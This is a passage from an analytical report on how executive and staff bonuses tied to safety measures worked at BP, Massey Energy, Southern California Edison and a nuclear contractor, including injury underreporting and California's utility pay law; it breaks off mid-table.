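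The 20% rise in Dudley's 2015 pay package came entirely from his pension. Without pension and retirement savings, his pay fell from $13.4 million to $13.1 million, according to Sharecast's *BP CEO Dudley's pay package jumps 20% in 2015* (2016). British rules require companies to multiply the yearly increase in a director's pension by 20, whereas BP considered 12 to 14 more typical for an American pension like Dudley's. The reported total was correct under the rules, but it was a poor measure of how BP had rewarded him for the year.

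Dudley seems to have been awarded the maximum bonus. He received nearly $1.4 million of it in cash. If that was a third of the total, as in 2014, the whole bonus was about 225% of his salary, the most BP allowed.

The cap on BP's bonus made safety matter less in a very good year. The measures could add up to 200 points, but BP's results for 2013 and 2014 imply that the full bonus was due at 150. If every financial and operating measure reached its maximum, the score would be 140 before counting safety. Directors would then need only 10 of the 60 possible safety points for the full bonus, so they could do badly on two of the three safety measures without losing any money.

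Ann Dowling, who had become the committee's chair, defended the 2015 payments as a reward for things the directors could control. These did not include the oil price or the continuing legal costs of the spill, which had happened before Dudley became chief executive. Holmström's work supports part of this defence, because executives do not control the oil price and tying bonuses to it mostly adds noise. But shareholders had borne the loss, and the pay plan shielded the directors from much of it.

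ShareSoc (2016), a society of individual British shareholders, urged its members to vote against BP's pay report. It thought chief executive Bob Dudley's pay was too high and blamed an overly complex scheme, with six measures in the bonus and five in the long-term plan. On 14 April 2016, 59.11% of votes went against the report, according to Fortune (2016). The vote was advisory, so BP could still pay Dudley.

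Shareholders had objected to BP's pay before. In April 2010, the month of the explosion, 38% voted against the committee's report, according to El Sayed and Gwilliam's *BP Boardroom Compensation 2001 2010 A Case Study*. In 2014 the figure was 16%.

The 2016 vote clearly affected the next award. BP reported Dudley's 2016 pay as $11.6 million, 40% less than the year before. Smedley's *BP Cuts CEO's Pay Package by 40%* attributes about half of the reduction to lower pension contributions and half to the committee's discretion. BP now gives the 2016 total as $11.9 million, with a bonus at 61% of its maximum.

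The committee's discretion therefore cost Dudley roughly $3.9 million, about nine times what he had lost in 2014 over missed safety targets. The committee could clearly make a large cut, but it made this one after BP had recorded top marks for safety, in response to shareholders who objected to the size of his pay.

The policy that followed in 2017 was simpler, but it also reduced the reward for safety. BP cut the safety weight from 30% to 20%, stopped counting leaks as a separate measure, and lowered the target bonus from 150% of salary to 112.5%. As a result, the bonus for safety results exactly on target fell from 45% of salary to 22.5%, or from about $834,000 to $417,000 on Dudley's salary of $1.854 million. The new policy did remove the problem with the ceiling, since a bonus now reached its maximum only at the maximum score.

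### BP's safety record since 2010

BP's most serious leaks and fires, known as Tier 1 events, have become much rarer. BP reported a 62% fall over the three years to 2014, which implies about 74 events in 2011. There were 28 in 2014, 16 in 2016, three in 2024 and five in 2025. Chance could not plausibly explain the drop from 74 to 28, although it could easily explain the rise in 2025.

The injury rate improved less, from 0.34 in 2009, before the disaster, to 0.307 in 2014. BP's largest improvement was in leaks, which can destroy a plant. At Texas City, leaks had become more frequent while the injury rate improved.

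| Year | Tier 1 events | Bonus as a share of its maximum | Chief executive's total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 74 | 67% | $8.3m |
| 2014 | 28 | 73% | $15.3m |
| 2016 | 16 | 61% | $11.9m |
| 2024 | 3 | 22.5% | £5.2m |
| 2025 | 5 | 79.5% | £5.3m |

BP executives could not expect a safer year to bring a larger bonus. The bonus paid 67% of the maximum in 2011, when BP had about 74 Tier 1 events, and 22.5% in 2024, when it had three. This was partly by design, because BP based its safety targets on improvement and gave most of the weight to other results.

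Pay may have contributed to the improvement, but much else changed at the same time. The US government tightened its rules on offshore drilling after the disaster. BP also had new leaders and was bringing sites across the group under a common operating management system, its set of rules for running them safely.

Asset sales also make the trend harder to interpret. BP sold many oil fields and plants to pay for the spill, and in 2013 it sold the Texas City refinery. Its bonus used the number of process safety events, not a rate per hour worked, so selling a leaky plant lowered the count even if the plant got no safer. Buying a business doesn't necessarily raise the count soon, because BP can leave new acquisitions out of its group safety figures for one to three years.

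The timing is also evidence against pay as the main cause. Tier 1 events fell from 16 in 2016 to three in 2024, even though BP cut the safety weight in 2017. The earlier, larger reward might have created habits that lasted, but the later fall happened without a 30% weight. A better test would compare BP's event rate with those of competitors that faced the same regulators and paid their executives differently.

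### The 2025 bonus and the changes for 2026

In 2025 half of the 30% weight that BP labels safety and sustainability went to carbon emissions. Process safety had the other 15%, split equally between Tier 1 events and the less serious Tier 2 events. The injury rate, which had still counted in 2017, was gone. BP set these ranges:

| Measure | Pays nothing | Target | Maximum | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
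| Tier 1 events | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Tier 2 events | 39 | 30 | 27 | 22 |

The results earned 87.5% of the maximum for process safety. At the chief executive's year-end salary of £1.508 million, that was worth about £445,000 over a full year. Before the committee considered the deaths, the whole scorecard came to 1.63 out of 2.

Four workers died in 2025. One was a contractor at Thorntons, a chain of petrol stations and shops, and the other three were at TravelCenters of America, a chain of truck stops that BP bought in 2023. Since 2024 BP has used a framework on fatalities to decide how deaths should affect bonuses. Before deciding on the deduction, the committee considers whether BP could have influenced or foreseen the death and what kind of failing led to it.

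The safety committee concluded that the Thorntons death had been unforeseeable and did not point to a wider problem. The pay committee still cut the score for everyone in the group bonus plan by 0.04, to 1.59. On the same full-year salary, that cost the chief executive about £68,000, or 15% of the bonus earned for process safety results.

The three deaths at TravelCenters did not lower the group score by any set amount. BP had excluded the business from its group safety figures until the end of 2025, and it made a larger cut to the local bonus plan instead. This can be defended because BP's executives had not built the truck stops' safety systems and needed time to change them. But they had decided to buy a business with about 20,000 employees and different risks, and the exclusion lasted through its first three years under their control. If the committee had deducted 0.04 for each of the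 four deaths, the chief executive would have lost about £271,000.

Murray Auchincloss, who left as chief executive in December, received £5.3 million for 2025. His long-term share award, which had no weighted safety measure, paid 23.3% of its maximum. The committee could have reduced the award after reviewing BP's long-term safety performance, but did not adjust it. BP also did not use malus or clawback.

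For 2026, BP has removed carbon emissions from the bonus but kept them in the long-term plan. Process safety keeps its 15% weight, operations count for 20% and financial results for 65%. Cutting costs, which BP added to the scorecard only in 2025, now counts for 30% of the bonus. Safety is therefore back to the weight it had in the 2009 bonus, before Deepwater Horizon, and cost reduction counts for twice as much as safety, compared with five times as much at Texas City.

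BP will also assess Tier 1 and Tier 2 events together, because Tier 1 events are now so few that it finds it hard to set a separate target for them. Combining them makes the measure less noisy but can hide a change in the most serious events. In 2025 Tier 1 events rose from three to five while Tier 2 events fell from 35 to 22, so a simple total would have improved from 38 to 27. BP will keep the deductions for deaths, and the committee plans to review how it makes them.

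The new chief executive, Meg O'Neill, started in April 2026 on a salary of £1.6 million. In a full year, she would earn £270,000 for exactly meeting her process safety targets and £540,000 for exactly meeting her cost reduction targets. Her yearly share grant can be worth up to £8 million, so a 3.4% rise in the value of the full grant would make up for losing the whole target payment for safety. BP put the policy behind these figures to its shareholders in April, and said it might propose further changes before the next vote was due in three years.

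## Safety bonuses in mining, from Massey Energy to the large miners

On 5 April 2010, two weeks before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey Energy, which owned the mine, had just awarded its chief executive, Don Blankenship, the maximum safety bonus for 2009. More of his pay depended on safety than was usual for a chief executive, but the only safety measure was an injury count that excluded deaths.

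### Blankenship's pay for 2009

Massey Energy's 2010 *Definitive Proxy Statement* to shareholders sets out his annual bonus and two larger awards of "units", each worth the price of one Massey share. All three measured safety by the number of non-fatal accidents per 200,000 hours worked that caused employees to miss workdays. An accident that kept a miner at home for three months counted the same as one that kept a miner at home for a day.

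| Measure | Weight in bonus | Weight in unit awards | Needed for the maximum | Result in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings before interest and taxes | 15% | 50% | $345 million | $227 million |
| Tons of coal produced and sold | 15% | 10% | 45 million | 36.7 million |
| Productivity of machines and crews | 10% | 30% | Several targets | Above threshold on all |
| Lost-time injury rate | 10% | 10% | 2% reduction | 13.9% reduction |
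| Environmental violations | 10% | None | 10% reduction | 16% reduction |
| Contracts fulfilled | 15% | None | 100% | 99.5% |
| Staff retention, succession and diversity | 25% | None | Several targets | Mostly at the maximum |

Production, counting both tonnage and productivity, therefore made up 25% of the bonus and 40% of the unit awards. Blankenship had no separate cost target. Cost per ton counted for 10% of the bonus of Chris Adkins, the chief operating officer, and 12.5% of the bonus of Baxter Phillips, the president. Phillips had no safety measure.

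Blankenship received a bonus of $1,278,000 and units worth $9.7 million. If the weights applied evenly up to the maximum, he earned about $225,000 of the bonus and $2.0 million of the units for the injury rate. Together, those amounts are roughly 15% of a package worth $15.1 million. Safety determined about 2% of target pay in the earlier example of a typical large company, so Massey's safety payment was large enough to notice. He earned nothing on the tonnage measure for 2009.

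However, the safety target was very easy to reach. Massey's compensation committee said its maximum targets required exceptional performance, but injuries could easily fall 2% by chance. According to an earnings call on Ticker, Massey announced a company-wide lost-time injury rate of 1.67 for 2009. At that rate, 6,000 employees working 2,000 hours each would have about 100 lost-time injuries a year, and two such years would typically differ by about 14 injuries through chance alone. A company whose safety had not changed would have had a better than 40% chance of earning the maximum, and even the 13.9% improvement is not much more than chance might produce.

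The committee had little power to correct the result. It had discretion over a quarter of the other executives' bonuses but none over Blankenship's. Massey's clawback policy covered only misconduct that led to a restatement of the accounts. In December 2009 a letter from the committee's chair (Foglesong, 2009) raised Blankenship's target bonus from $900,000 to $1.5 million for each of the next two years. The letter let the committee adjust results within the limits of US tax rules. It also expressly allowed the committee to cut the bonus by up to 5% of the maximum, but only if it was dissatisfied with his succession planning.

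### Injuries missing from the record

Massey used its injury rate to defend itself after the explosion. According to WVIA (2010), lost-time injuries were the only safety category in Blankenship's pay, and the company responded that it had beaten the industry average in 17 of the past 19 years. In its *Definitive Additional Materials*, a presentation to shareholders, Massey claimed a rate of only 0.79 for the first three months of 2010.

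As at Transocean, the company-wide average did not reveal a much worse record at one site, Upper Big Branch. The *Fatality and Injury Summary* for the mine lists 14 lost-time injuries among its employees in 2009, a rate of 5.81, about three and a half times Massey's company-wide figure. The mine's rate had been 6.07 in 2008.

Even an injury rate of 5.81 may be too low. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) audited the mine's records after the explosion and found twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company had reported. We can't calculate an exact corrected injury rate from this, because mines must also report some accidents that injure nobody. The audit found unreported roof falls as well as injuries, according to Schmidt in *Some Massey accidents not reported*. The rate would be 11.6 if the 14 injuries were half of the true number, but 5.81 would be right if they already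 included the injuries the audit found.

The state's governor appointed a separate panel, led by a former head of MSHA. Its report, *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), identified more than two dozen injuries at the mine that Massey had failed to report. It also cited an investigation by reporters at American University, according to which the US Department of Labor had found that Massey misstated injury data by as much as 37%. Adding 37% to the 14 injuries would give a rate of about 8.

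The panel suspected that social pressure discouraged some miners from reporting how badly they were hurt. A large board outside the mine's bathhouse listed reportable injuries, with space for the injured worker's name. The panel argued that such a board could make miners fear retaliation and their workmates' disapproval.

Later audits found the same problem at other Massey mines. At two of them, Randolph and Justice No. 1, the company had left out or misreported 24 injuries in 2010, according to NPR's *Feds Still Finding Problems At Old Massey Mines* (2011). Those injuries led to 1,125 lost working days, an average of 47 per injury, so they were not borderline first-aid cases. The Department of Labor reported that 39 audits across the country found 76 unreported or underreported injuries, 47 of them unreported injuries at six former Massey mines.

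MSHA chose to audit mines where missing injuries might have affected its enforcement, so these audits do not give a fair estimate of underreporting across the industry. According to MSHA's *2 West Virginia coal mines formerly owned by Massey Energy receive PPOV*, the agency wanted to know whether failing to report injuries had helped the mines avoid a notice of a "potential pattern of violations", a step towards tougher enforcement. The comparison with other companies was also incomplete, because two mines owned by Peabody Energy, the largest US coal producer, had not yet handed over their records.

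The audits also reveal a motive for hiding injuries that is unrelated to bonuses. Blankenship's bonus depended on the percentage change between 2008 and 2009, so he gained only if a larger share of injuries went unrecorded in 2009 than in 2008. In the example of 100 injuries in 2009, the 2008 figure would be 116. Leaving about 14 injuries out of the 2009 count, but none out of the 2008 count, would turn a result below the maximum into the one Massey reported. Enough injuries were missing at Upper Big Branch alone to make that possible, but no published audit compares the whole company's true counts for the two years.

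### Hazards missing from the record

US law requires coal mines to inspect for hazards before and during every shift, and weekly in some areas, and to record what they find in a book that miners and federal inspectors can read. MSHA found that Upper Big Branch kept internal production and maintenance reports that listed hazards missing from the official book. An MSHA official explained in Safety+Health's *MSHA* that a mine may legally keep two books but may not leave hazards out of the official one.

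The omitted hazards were the kinds that caused the disaster. On 1 March 2010 a maintenance report noted that a crew had removed eight water sprays from the longwall shearer, the machine that cuts coal along a wide face, and run it without them for the rest of the shift. The sprays cool sparks and push away methane. The next evening a production report recorded 1.5% methane in one part of the mine and an hour's stoppage to clear it. Neither hazard appeared in the official book. Miners told MSHA that managers pressed them not to record hazards there, and McAteer and colleagues found that a section boss who stopped work over bad ventilation had instructions to write only "downtime".

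MSHA concluded that worn cutting bits on the shearer probably ignited a small pocket of methane. The fire then spread through coal dust for more than two miles of tunnels. Mines prevent this by covering coal dust with crushed limestone, known as rock dust, which absorbs the heat.

Managers followed production far more closely. They received reports on the longwall's output every 30 minutes, and six numbers, such as how fast crews loaded coal and bolted the roof, went to senior management. The daily forms had no line for rock dust. According to one witness, the mine's president threatened to get rid of a whole crew after its foreman stopped production to repair the ventilation. Blankenship wrote to a US senator in June 2010 that Massey did not put profits ahead of safety. He cited more than 120 company rules and equipment improvements that went beyond the law, and a 90% fall in the lost-time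 accident rate. McAteer and colleagues accepted that items like reflective clothing and seat belts were good practice, but pointed out that these items did nothing about ventilation or coal dust.

### What a death costs an executive

Massey counted only non-fatal accidents in the rate that determined Blankenship's bonus for 2010, so the deaths of 29 miners in the explosion would not have raised it. Another 23 miners had died at Massey's mines in the ten years before the explosion, so deaths were not rare enough to justify leaving them out.

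Large mining companies have made much bigger cuts to executive pay after disasters. In November 2015 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Samarco, a Brazilian company that BHP and Vale owned in equal shares, and killed 19 people. BHP paid its chief executive, Andrew Mackenzie, no bonus for the financial year, and his total pay fell by about half, to $2.2 million. In January 2019 one of Vale's own waste dams, near the town of Brumadinho, collapsed and killed 270 people. Within days Vale's board suspended executives' variable pay and shareholder dividends.

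In both cases directors used their discretion after the event instead of applying a deduction they had set beforehand. BHP did not manage Samarco day to day, so a measure limited to the sites it ran would have left out the dam, much as BP's left out its truck stops. But discretion leaves executives unable to know in advance how much pay they will lose after a death, and a board may never use it for deaths that happen one at a time.

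The table shows what Blankenship would have lost under several rules after a single death, based on his published 2009 pay. BP's deduction for a death in 2025 cut the bonus by about 2.5%, which would have been about $31,000 of Blankenship's $1,278,000 bonus.

| Rule | Blankenship's loss after one death |
|---|---|
| Massey's non-fatal injury measure | Nothing |
| BP's deduction of 2025, applied to the annual bonus | $31,000 |
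| Loss of the safety part of the bonus | About $225,000 |
| Loss of the whole bonus, as at BHP after Samarco | $1.28 million |
| Loss of the safety part of the bonus and unit awards | About $2.2 million |
| Loss of the whole bonus and all the unit awards | $11.0 million |

Under BP's deduction, Blankenship would still have made a lot of money in a year with two deaths and a slightly lower injury rate. The $62,000 deduction would have taken back only about 3% of what he earned from the injury measure. A deduction this small is a sign of disapproval, but it is unlikely to change a decision about ventilation.

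### Bad luck and late penalties

Executives can object that a deduction for deaths punishes them for bad luck, since one of two equally careful companies may lose a miner to a freak accident. Blankenship made a related argument when he told a Senate committee that Massey's number of deaths was about average for a big producer working in difficult underground conditions.

The American University reporters compared Massey with Peabody, which had six deaths from 2000 to 2009. Massey produced 17.5 million tons of coal per death, and Peabody produced 296 million. The comparison favors Peabody because much of its coal came from surface mines, which need fewer workers per ton and have no risk of an underground explosion. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that Massey was average.

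The two records also help show how much luck matters. Massey averaged 2.3 deaths a year before the explosion and Peabody 0.6. If deaths happen independently at those rates, the chance of at least one death in a given year is 45% for a company like Peabody and 90% for a company like Massey. Under a rule that cancels the safety bonus after any death, executives at the safer company would therefore lose the bonus in almost half of all years.

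Counting deaths over three years works much better. The safer company would exceed a limit of three deaths only about 11% of the time, and the more dangerous one about 91%. These percentages are too precise, because real deaths sometimes come in groups, as they did at Upper Big Branch. The method also wouldn't work for a smaller company, which would have too few deaths. At a large miner, though, deaths are frequent enough to provide some evidence about management, unlike explosions at a single refinery.

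A board can also examine the cause of each death, as BP does. Both investigations of Upper Big Branch found that Massey could have prevented the explosion. But such investigations take time, particularly when executives don't cooperate. Eighteen Massey officials, including Blankenship, invoked their right against self-incrimination and declined interviews. The governor's panel reported 13 months after the explosion, and MSHA took more than 18 months.

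Massey usually paid annual bonuses at the end of February, so the 2009 bonuses would have been paid about five weeks before the explosion. According to Schmidt's *Blankenship to net $US12M retirement*, Blankenship left at the end of 2010 entitled to $12 million in two payments, the second due in July 2011, plus health insurance and a consulting fee of $5,000 a month.

If Massey had instead withheld the $9.7 million of units for three years and made their release depend on safety, as BP did with deferred bonus shares, its directors could still have cancelled them when the reports came out. Cancelling pay can't help the people who have died, but an executive who knows the rule beforehand has a reason to ask about ventilation.

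### Paying for checks of critical safeguards

Large miners such as Rio Tinto now have supervisors regularly check "critical controls", the safeguards whose failure could kill someone. A board can tie bonuses to completing these checks, but people can tick the boxes without checking anything, as they did at Texas City.

Upper Big Branch is a useful test of this objection because the inspections required by law were much the same kind of check. Some examiners filled in the book without taking measurements. A bonus for completed inspections would have counted those of the examiner responsible for testing the air behind the longwall, even though his gas detector had been switched off since 18 March, more than two weeks before the explosion.

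Yet the official book contained a clear warning. Between 10 March and 4 April 2010, examiners asked for rock dust on the conveyor belts 561 times, and the book shows that crews applied it only 65 times, or 11.6%. From January to April, there were 1,834 requests from the mine's working sections, and crews met 302 of them. The number of inspections was therefore a useless measure, but the share of reported hazards that were fixed would have revealed the danger.

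That share was informative partly because nobody's bonus depended on it. If managers had been paid for raising it, they could have discouraged examiners from asking for rock dust, or written "dusted" after each request. A physical test is harder to fake, but Massey had never had its dust analysed, although its general counsel said after the explosion that the mine appeared to have been very well rock-dusted. MSHA took 1,803 samples and found that 79% failed the federal standard. These results agree with the examiners' book and with what miners told investigators, but they are not an exact record of earlier conditions because the explosion had disturbed the dust.

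Massey could also have tied Blankenship's bonus to reducing safety violations, as it already did with environmental violations. In 2009, federal inspectors issued 515 safety citations at Upper Big Branch and ordered miners out of parts of the mine at nearly 19 times the national rate. Massey told shareholders that a committee of senior managers reviewed new violations every week, but safety violations did not affect his bonus. Outside inspectors have no stake in the result, but staff at the mine's entrance routinely warned crews underground that inspectors had arrived, giving them time to improve the ventilation or hide a hazard.

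Unannounced checks by someone who doesn't share in the bonus would deal with much of this, if managers act on the findings. In January 2006 Blankenship sent one of his troubleshooters to Massey's Aracoma mine, where local managers had reported that "everything was okay". The troubleshooter wrote back that it was not, and six days later a fire on a conveyor belt there killed two miners.

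## Utilities, falsified injury records and California's executive pay law

Massey based part of its chief executive's pay on its injury rate. In the utility business, regulators and customers have also paid whole companies for low injury rates, and in two cases investigators later examined the injury records. Southern California Edison, an electric utility, had to refund its rewards and pay a fine. A safety manager at Stone & Webster Construction, a contractor at nuclear plants, went to prison. Under a 2019 law, a California state office now reviews the design of executive pay at the state's electric utilities.

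### Edison's rewards from its regulator

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) traditionally let utilities charge customers enough to cover approved costs and a return for shareholders. In the 1990s it added "performance based ratemaking", under which a utility earned extra money for beating benchmarks and lost money for missing them. The CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) explains how this worked at Edison from 1997 to 2003.

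For customer satisfaction, a survey firm telephoned customers and asked them to rate Edison's service from 1 to 5, or "5+" if they were delighted. Edison took the percentage of 5 and 5+ scores in each of four parts of its business and averaged them. The first benchmark was 64%, and an average within three points of it earned nothing. Above that range,

yearly reward = $2 million × (average percentage − 67), up to $10 million

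An average of 70% therefore earned $6 million. Below 61%, Edison owed a penalty on the same scale.

The safety measure was the number of recordable injuries and first-aid cases per 200,000 hours worked. The CPUC based the first benchmark, 13.0, on Edison's own records for 1987 to 1993, and the company earned a reward if its rate was more than 0.3 below that. Edison collected $20 million for 1997 to 2000 and claimed another $15 million for the next three years. CPUC staff calculated that the maximum safety penalty for the same seven years was also $35 million, so Edison claimed the maximum reward every year if rewards and penalties had the same limit.

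The table shows the counts Edison reported. The last column estimates the rate by assuming 12,500 employees who each worked 2,000 hours a year.

| Year | First-aid cases | Recordable injuries | Total | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 511 | 702 | 1,213 | 9.7 |
| 1998 | 320 | 684 | 1,004 | 8.0 |
| 1999 | 227 | 586 | 813 | 6.5 |
| 2000 | 174 | 457 | 631 | 5.0 |
| 2001 | 96 | 413 | 509 | 4.1 |
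| 2002 | 72 | 299 | 371 | 3.0 |

These figures should have made both Edison and the CPUC suspicious. Workers need a bandage or an ice pack far more often than they need a doctor, yet Edison reported fewer first-aid cases than recordable injuries every year. Edison reported 72 first-aid cases for the entire company in 2002, but later found 185 unreported cases from that year at the Mohave power station alone.

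Edison argued that its records had always missed first-aid cases, so the benchmark was too low as well as the results. It also considered the measure unworkable, because thousands of people doing physical work would have to report every use of a plaster. That is a reasonable criticism of the measure, but constant undercounting doesn't fit the trend. If Edison had missed the same proportion of first-aid cases every year, recorded cases should have fallen roughly in line with recordable injuries. They fell by 86% between 1997 and 2002, while recordable injuries fell by 57%, so the undercounting probably got worse while Edison was earning rewards.

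No one had settled what to count, either. The Edison manager who developed the measure testified that he did not clearly understand what "first aid" meant, although California's regulations list 14 treatments that qualify. When the CPUC reviewed the scheme halfway through, Edison proposed no changes to the safety measure and the CPUC agreed.

The CPUC later replaced the benchmark with one based on the latest seven years of data, which lowered it to 9.8 in 2002 and 8.6 in 2003. Recalculating the benchmark stops a company from collecting money indefinitely for an old improvement. But leaving injuries out of one year's figures then makes later targets harder to meet, which gives people a reason to leave out more.

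### How injuries stayed off Edison's record

Edison's employees had their own reason to keep injury numbers low. A bonus plan called Results Sharing, which customers funded in full through their electricity bills, paid staff partly for meeting safety goals. The maximum bonus for union members had risen from $400 to about $3,600 a year by 1999. In the unit that ran the power lines, safety and customer satisfaction together decided 40% of the bonus in 2000, so safety alone was worth less than $1,440 to a union member there.

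Even this small sum seems to have affected reporting. Some employees told Edison's investigators that safety bonuses were too small to matter, but many more employees and supervisors named them as a reason for not reporting minor injuries, along with rewards like free meals and cinema tickets. The effect was stronger when a whole group shared a bonus, because a worker who reported a sprain would cost colleagues money. Bonuses that grew with each injury-free period added to the pressure. Other workers stayed quiet because they accepted aches as part of the job or feared discipline for the unsafe act that had injured them.

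Employees kept injuries out of the records by treating themselves or going to their own doctors instead of the company's, and supervisors advised or tolerated recording days off as sick leave or holiday. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine* adds that safety managers at the San Onofre nuclear plant recorded injuries as having happened at home and pressed doctors to close cuts with adhesive strips instead of stitches.

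The use of adhesive strips suggests that people had the Results Sharing bonus in mind rather than the regulator's reward to the company. Under California's rules, a cut closed with strips is a first-aid case, while one closed with stitches is a recordable injury. The regulator's measure counted both, so switching to strips gained the company nothing under that measure if staff reported the case honestly. Results Sharing counted only recordable injuries, so the same switch helped the staff bonus. The CPUC likewise found that the Results Sharing goals motivated employees to underreport recordable injuries.

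In 1999 Edison's own auditors found that the company had left more than 100 recordable injuries out of its 1998 log. Edison had reported an 8% fall in injuries, but with those included, the count had risen by at least 4%. An extra 100 injuries would have raised the rate in the table only to about 8.8, so Edison would still have earned its reward from the regulator. But a rise instead of a fall could easily decide whether a department met a yearly goal. A draft review at San Onofre in 2000 found that staff had misclassified 30 of about 100 injuries, including 13 that they should have recorded.

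The misclassification at San Onofre lasted five years. The plant's safety group, with the support of its managers, refused to reclassify most of the disputed cases, even though the company's legal, audit and workers' compensation departments knew about the dispute. Witnesses from the Utility Workers Union testified that managers there had disciplined people who reported injuries, questioned them in intimidating interviews and transferred managers who objected. Edison did not deny this, but said it had made no significant difference to the statistics or the rewards.

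### The refunds and the fine

The injury figures came under full investigation only because of a fraud in the customer surveys. In March 2003 a senior vice president received an anonymous letter alleging that planners, who design electrical connections for customers, were giving the survey firm wrong telephone numbers. Internal reviewers concluded that the errors were accidental. After a second letter in November accused managers of encouraging the practice, Edison hired outside lawyers, who confirmed that planners had scrambled the numbers of unhappy customers or replaced them with those of friends and relatives. Planners also told customers that any score below 5 counted as a failure. Satisfaction scores had risen by 20% to 30% after half the experienced planners retired.

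Edison then examined its other measures and gave the CPUC its reports. It offered to give up all $35 million of its safety rewards, but disputed most of the other sums. The CPUC ordered the following:

| Source of the money | Refund to customers | Claims given up |
|---|---|---|
| Customer satisfaction rewards | $28.0 million | $20 million |
| Safety rewards | $20.0 million | $15 million |
| Customers' payments for staff bonuses | $32.7 million | None |
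| Total | $80.7 million | $35 million |

Edison also paid a $30 million fine, less than 4% of its 2006 profit. The CPUC's staff had asked for up to $102 million, and Edison had suggested $2.5 million. The CPUC chose a moderate figure because Edison had investigated itself thoroughly, reported what it found and waived its right to keep its lawyers' interview notes private.

Edison wanted to repay only the 30% of its customer satisfaction rewards that depended on planners and meter readers, where it had found problems. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates, a consumer office within the CPUC, and The Utility Reform Network, an independent group, wanted Edison to repay all of the rewards. The CPUC sided with the advocates, agreeing that a company caught falsifying part of a measure should not keep money earned from the rest.

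The CPUC was more cautious about the safety penalty. Its staff argued that Edison should pay the maximum for every year, another $35 million, because it had made its true injury rate impossible to know. The CPUC called this too speculative. Its caution is understandable, since nobody could show that Edison's workers had become less safe, but it creates an awkward incentive. Under the scheme, an honest utility with a high injury rate would have paid the penalty, while one that made its own records unreliable avoided it and faced only a refund and whatever fine the CPUC chose.

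A rough calculation shows how weak the deterrent was. Edison claimed $83 million in rewards for safety and satisfaction. If accurate figures would have earned it nothing, and getting caught meant losing the rewards and paying $30 million, cheating would have been profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 73%. This ignores legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, and accurate figures might have earned Edison some of the money. But the investigation began seven years into the scheme and depended on an anonymous letter about a different measure.

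Edison settled the case in 2009 and agreed not to propose another customer satisfaction or worker safety incentive for its shareholders until the end of its 2015 rate cycle. According to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement* (2009), the ban did not cover staff bonus plans such as Results Sharing, so Edison could keep paying its employees for low injury counts. The settlement gave no money to the anonymous informant or informants, though the CPUC said it might consider rewards for whistleblowers in future schemes.

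### Stone & Webster's bonuses at three nuclear plants

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government, hired Stone & Webster to maintain and modify its Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar nuclear plants and to help restart a reactor at Browns Ferry. TVA paid the firm bonuses for meeting performance goals, one of which depended on injury rates, according to ISHN's *Contractor falsified safety, health records in order to collect bonuses* (2012). The firm also kept the injury records used to calculate those rates.

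Walter Cardin, the firm's safety manager at Browns Ferry, understated the number and severity of injuries at the three plants between 2004 and 2006. His trial covered more than 80 injuries, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced*, 2013). These were much more serious than the injuries Edison's workers hid, which were mostly sprains and cuts. Some employees testified that the fraud had delayed their medical treatment or prevented them from getting it.

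The false rates brought Stone & Webster more than $2.5 million in bonuses. That is an average of about $31,000 for each of 80 injuries, although an injury that pushed the rate over a bonus threshold would have cost the firm far more.

TVA noticed discrepancies in the firm's official injury log and reported them to the workplace safety agency, OSHA. OSHA fined the firm $153,600 for 84 incidents, according to ENR's *Shaw Group Unit Fined $6.2 Million for Recordkeeping Improprieties*. The fine was about $1,800 an incident and only 6% of the bonuses. TVA's inspector general also questioned $895,000 of safety rewards for the reactor restart, and a TVA official later said TVA had stopped paying such rewards.

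Proving deliberate fraud took far more work than spotting the discrepancies. The inspector general's office spent six years on the case, reviewed over 500,000 documents and interviewed hundreds of people. Cardin denied at trial that he had known the bonuses depended on his classifications, but investigators had found emails he wrote about the link, and papers about it in his desk drawers. A jury convicted him of eight counts of major fraud in November 2012. In April 2013 a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison, partly because he had lied in his testimony.

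The firm had already settled the government's civil claims for $6.2 million and accepted two years of monitoring by the inspector general. Prosecutors described the repayment as twice the bonuses. With a repayment of that size, cheating is profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below one half, so the firm faced a stronger deterrent than Edison did. If the chance is one in four, the firm would have to repay four times the bonus to make cheating unprofitable. Cardin's sentence is a separate deterrent because it shows that the person who classifies injuries risks prison even when the bonus goes to the employer.

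Both cases involved workers' injuries, which leave evidence in medical notes, time sheets and compensation claims. An inspector who did not see the accident can still check the official log against those records. Studies across many companies estimate how often injuries are left out of the log when nobody makes that comparison.

### What California requires of executive pay

California regulated executive pay mainly because power lines can start wildfires, rather than because of worker injuries. When the legislature passed the law in July 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was in bankruptcy after fires that its equipment had started. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019) added section 8389 to the state's Public Utilities Code. Under that section, each electric utility can get a safety certificate if it meets certain conditions, including approval of its executive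 pay structure.

At first a division of the CPUC reviewed the pay structures, as the Wildfire Safety Division (2020) set out in its guidance. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, a separate state office known as Energy Safety, now does so. The process has four steps:

1. Energy Safety publishes guidelines after taking public comments. For its 2026 guidelines it allowed 30 days for comments and then a further period for replies.
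2. The utility submits its pay structure for all executive officers.
3. Energy Safety must approve the structure if it meets the principles in the law.
4. The utility uses the approval, with proof that it meets the other conditions, to apply for a certificate that lasts 12 months.

The other conditions include an approved wildfire plan, evidence that the utility is carrying it out, and a board safety committee whose members have relevant experience. According to Energy Safety (2023), an approved pay structure satisfies two of the seven conditions because the law deals with pay in two separate paragraphs.

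One paragraph applies to all executive officers and requires a structure that makes safety a priority and protects the public and the utility's finances, with measures that are "measurable and enforceable". The other applies to new or amended contracts and is more detailed. The table follows FindLaw's January 2026 text of section 8389.

| Part of pay | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
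|---|---|---|
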